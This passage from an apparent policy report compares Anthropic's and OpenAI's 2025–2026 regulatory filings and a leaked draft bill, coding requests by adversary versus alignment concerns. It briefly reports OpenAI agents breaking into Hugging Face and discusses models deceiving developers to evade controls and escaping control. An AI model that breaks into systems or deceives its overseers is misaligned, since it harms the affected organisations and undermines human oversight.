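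One request in Anthropic's response to the same consultation is hard to code. Anthropic (2025) asked for a government study of security requirements that might "ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". Control over a model that acts by itself could mean keeping it within its instructions, which would make this a request about alignment. But the request ends a list about protecting laboratories, which Anthropic introduced by discussing theft and bad actors. It is coded under both alignment and adversaries because the wording includes control as well as security. A stricter reader would code it only under adversaries, leaving no request about alignment in the coded part of the filing.

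| Document | Adversaries | Alignment failure | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Action Plan response, March 2025 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| OpenAI's Action Plan response, March 2025 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Altman's Senate testimony, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's filing, October 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 33 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

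The coding is this report's own. The first row covers Anthropic's proposals on security, energy and purchasing, and the last covers seven main provisions described in press accounts of the bill. Another reader would split or merge some requests and get different totals, though most of the zeros would probably stay the same. Each item counts equally, so a study has the same weight as a power to block a model. The table covers only two companies, so it can't show what Google, Microsoft or Meta wanted.

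### What the companies wanted in 2025

In the four documents from 2025, the two companies made 95 requests, of which 30 concerned adversaries and one touched on alignment failure. The other 64 concerned neither, so other topics took up more of the requests than security did. OpenAI's October filing (Lehane, 2025), for example, is mostly about electricity. In it, OpenAI asked for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. The company cited the rivalry with China to justify requests for power lines, permits and tax credits.

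Anthropic asked mostly for security measures. It wanted limits on Nvidia's H20 chip, anti-smuggling agreements with some countries that host large data centres, and a lower limit on the size of chip orders that need no licence. It also asked the government to build up its ability to test models for "national security uses and misuses", mainly in biology and hacking. It did not yet ask for compulsory tests, writing that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the means to gather such evidence.

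OpenAI also wanted a stronger government testing body. A generous reader could code some of these requests as both, because the testers might choose to study alignment, but neither filing mentions that possibility.

OpenAI's request for protection from state rules may be the one in its filings that matters most for alignment, though the table counts it in neither category. In March 2025, the company proposed that firms joining a voluntary federal partnership be protected from state rules on frontier models, and gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such rules. It argued that these rules helped China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies. In October, a month after California passed SB 53, Lehane proposed similar protection for companies that partner with CAISI, the federal testing institute. He wrote that the federal government should have "a singular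 leadership role" on national security.

SB 53 covers alignment failure. Anthropic's published compliance framework under the law covers sabotage by AI and loss of control as well as hacking and weapons. OpenAI's proposal would have exempted companies from a state law that also covers loss of control if they volunteered for tests that mostly concern national security. Of all the requests in the set, this comes closest to making national-security concerns crowd out alignment concerns in law, although Congress did not enact it.

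### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Fifteen months after its Action Plan response, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for binding rules. The rules would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

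Developers would have five main duties:

- **Publish.** Each developer would issue a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable or less protected model, and a risk report at least every six months.
- **Report incidents.** It would tell a government agency about serious ones within 15 days.
- **Accept outside evaluation.** An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and then publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.
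- **Protect its models.** It would guard their weights against outsiders and insiders, and test its own defences.
- **Answer for false statements.** Fines would grow with revenue and repeated violations, and employees who reported problems would have legal protection.

Anthropic also wants government to be able to block or deter the release of a dangerous model, but it offers options instead of choosing a method. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go through a court or bar it from relying on its own judgement of the risk.

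These testing and reporting duties treat loss of control the same way as weapons and hacking, so 14 requests count as both. They are much more specific than the word "alignment" in Amodei's statement the following month. A developer would have to assess the risk of losing control of its models, publish its reasoning and let an outsider dispute it.

The framework's second part, on preparing society for attacks, is much less balanced. It contains 13 requests on biology and 15 on cybersecurity, including stockpiles of respirators and faster repair of software flaws, but none on loss of control. Anthropic calls that agenda "less mature" and mentions as promising directions detecting systems that have escaped their developers' control and building the means to shut them down. The explanation is reasonable, since public health agencies have prepared for epidemics for generations and nobody has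 comparable experience with loss of control. But a government following the framework would spend nearly all its new money on defending against adversaries.

The definition of a reportable incident leaves another gap. Anthropic lists four kinds:

1. theft of a model's weights or malicious changes to them
2. harm from one of the catastrophic risks
3. loss of control that causes death or injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe

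When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, no injuries were reported, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive its staff. The company might therefore have had no duty to report the most serious alignment failure of the summer. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has an almost identical list. But it counts any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so regulators could learn of near misses that might otherwise go unreported.

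### Mythos as proof

Amodei's essay accompanying the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why Anthropic moved from asking for transparency to asking for binding rules. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real problems. He writes that Mythos Preview, which later showed what models could do to computer security, "proves beyond doubt" that models are tools of strategic consequence. He adds that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind".

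He compares frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground until they pass safety tests. In March 2025, Anthropic had tied compulsory testing to evidence of national security risks, and it was now in effect saying that this condition had been met. Once it had such evidence, it asked for tests that also covered loss of control. This is the clearest example in the filings of a developer using a security argument to support an alignment request.

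The argument is stronger for hacking than for alignment. Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws did not show that it would act against its developer's wishes. When Amodei argued in June for testing loss of control, he was therefore extrapolating that because one predicted danger had arrived, governments should prepare for the others. The break-ins disclosed from July onwards gave him more direct evidence.

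The essay also repeats Anthropic's usual requests about China. Amodei endorses two bills on chip controls, MATCH and OVERWATCH, and proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". That fairly describes the section on geopolitics, but the rules on testing come first in the essay and would apply to American companies regardless of what China did.

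OpenAI had published its own plan for federal oversight eight days before the framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's release. In mid-July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. The remaining disagreement was largely over what should happen when a model fails.

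### What the leaked bill changed

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The two texts differ a good deal:

| Subject | June framework | Leaked bill | Result |
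|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research | All four appear, but automated research is not a separate ground for blocking a model | Mostly kept |
| Evaluators | Published standards, ratings and possibly licences | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Weakened |
| Blocking a model | Several options, some without a court | Only a federal court can do it, at the Commerce Department's request | Weakened |
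| Later changes | An agency could update guidance | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Dropped |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Condition dropped |

To get a court order, the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

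*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which has standards and licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned in June of the same danger, which it called "evaluator shopping", and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random.

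Under the draft, a judge deciding whether to block a model would rule "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

These changes would weaken alignment rules more than misuse rules. A government lawyer can show a judge that a model writes working exploits. It is much harder to show that a model will probably deceive its developer, and harder still to show that the resulting catastrophe is imminent. None of the summer's break-ins came close to a billion dollars in reported damage. So the bill still covered alignment, but gave government a power it could seldom use against a misaligned model.

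Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, with better provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated research. Anthropic evidently still cared about alignment, but it had become more interested in limiting what officials could do to a developer, and the events of June would explain why. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

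### Anthropic's explanations

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. He said the company would revise the draft to give states a larger role, such as in setting standards for evaluators, and that it was time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law. He defended a meaningful legal standard for blocking but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He added that the bill would not replace export controls, which the Commerce Department had used against Fable 5. If so, the bill would not protect Anthropic from another action of that kind.

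In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length and rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace and chemical safety. He argues that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also thinks any draft a company circulates becomes a starting point for negotiation, even if the company would prefer something stronger.

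In a December post, Amodei gave a different account. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language, that his team had gone beyond the task, and that he had never read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also wrote that if he had seriously been trying to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), which quotes the post in Chinese.

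That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Both could be sincere, since a large company's lobbyists and its chief executive may disagree about what counts as a serious proposal. But legislators saw the draft without hearing Amodei's doubts about it. The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were willing to accept, but weaker evidence of what the company most wanted.

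Amodei was answering Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders say sensible things about legislation and that people should now judge the company by its actions. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) lists five measures that Amodei's post says Anthropic will support: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and a power to delay or stop dangerous releases. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

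The waiting periods mainly target alignment failure, and none of the five depends on a foreign enemy. They are much further from becoming law than chip controls. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### State bills

Anthropic began working on state laws before it had published any misuse report. Amodei says that during the fight over SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote several possible structures for the bill, drafted most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. Anthropic later supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei believes the company played a key part in making the Illinois law the strongest in the country. He also says it has pushed Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for laws stronger than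 SB 53.

The Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the proposal. All three chief executives had supported outside scrutiny in principle that summer, so the dispute shows their positions better than their general statements do. It also shows how much the leaked bill would have set back Anthropic's own campaign, since that bill would have overridden state rules on evaluation.

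CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest had made little progress, while more modest ones that matched companies' existing practices had become law. That record supports Amodei's description of Anthropic's strategy as pragmatic. It is also consistent with regulatory capture, since such laws require little change from the leading companies. The Massachusetts proposal fits that theory less well, since an outside evaluation every four months would be a real burden for Anthropic too.

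State bills contain more about developers' duties and less about China partly because states cannot control chip exports or direct the intelligence agencies. A company lobbying a state can ask for disclosure, testing and reporting, which are the tools that can cover alignment. Comparing Anthropic's state and federal requests would therefore exaggerate any effect of security framing.

### Why lobbying disclosures cannot be coded

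Federal lobbying disclosures are the only policy filings that cover companies' private meetings in a standard form. They name the lobbyists, bills and agencies involved but not the company's position, so a company that wanted to strengthen the FRONTIER Act could file the same entry as one that wanted to defeat it. Companies also do not have to divide their spending between bills, so a reader cannot compare what they spent lobbying on chip controls and on safety testing.

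The public learned that Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves only because someone leaked the text. An entry about AI safety legislation in a lobbying disclosure would not have included that detail. Disclosures also omit much of the effort to influence policy. Amodei says that Anthropic paid to support opponents of Leading the Future, a campaign group that fights AI regulation, and such spending does not count as lobbying.

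### Did security language bring the alignment requests?

Anthropic's filings came to include more requests about both alignment and adversaries. Of the requests on either subject, 1 of 16 (6%) covered alignment in its 2025 response, compared with 14 of 47 (30%) in its June 2026 framework. That share should have fallen if security framing simply crowded out alignment. OpenAI's two filings from 2025 contain no alignment requests, so there were none for the framing to displace.

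The rise does not show that security framing caused the new requests, because Anthropic's documents differ in purpose and audience as well as date. The 2025 response answered the administration's question about how to strengthen American dominance in AI, whereas Anthropic itself chose the framework's subject. *2028*, which Anthropic published only weeks before the framework, contains no request about alignment failure, so its documents from the same season can differ as much as those written more than a year apart.

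Better models could also have increased both kinds of request. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months. A model as good at hacking as Mythos gives officials reason to worry about spies and researchers reason to worry about what the model might do by itself. Both worries would grow even if neither influenced the other.

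The history of the wording gives some evidence about its cause. California's SB 53 covered loss of control in September 2025, two months before the espionage report and seven months before Mythos Preview. Anthropic took its definition of catastrophic risk from that law, and its leaked bill used California's damage thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the safety frameworks required by the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, also closely follow state laws.

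Much of the content of the federal alignment proposals already existed when the security alarm began. The alarm may have made Washington willing to consider them. Drafts and messages from congressional offices could support this explanation if they showed that members first wanted tests for hacking or biological weapons and later agreed to add tests for loss of control. The published bills show only the final wording, which would look the same if those members had wanted all of these tests from the start.
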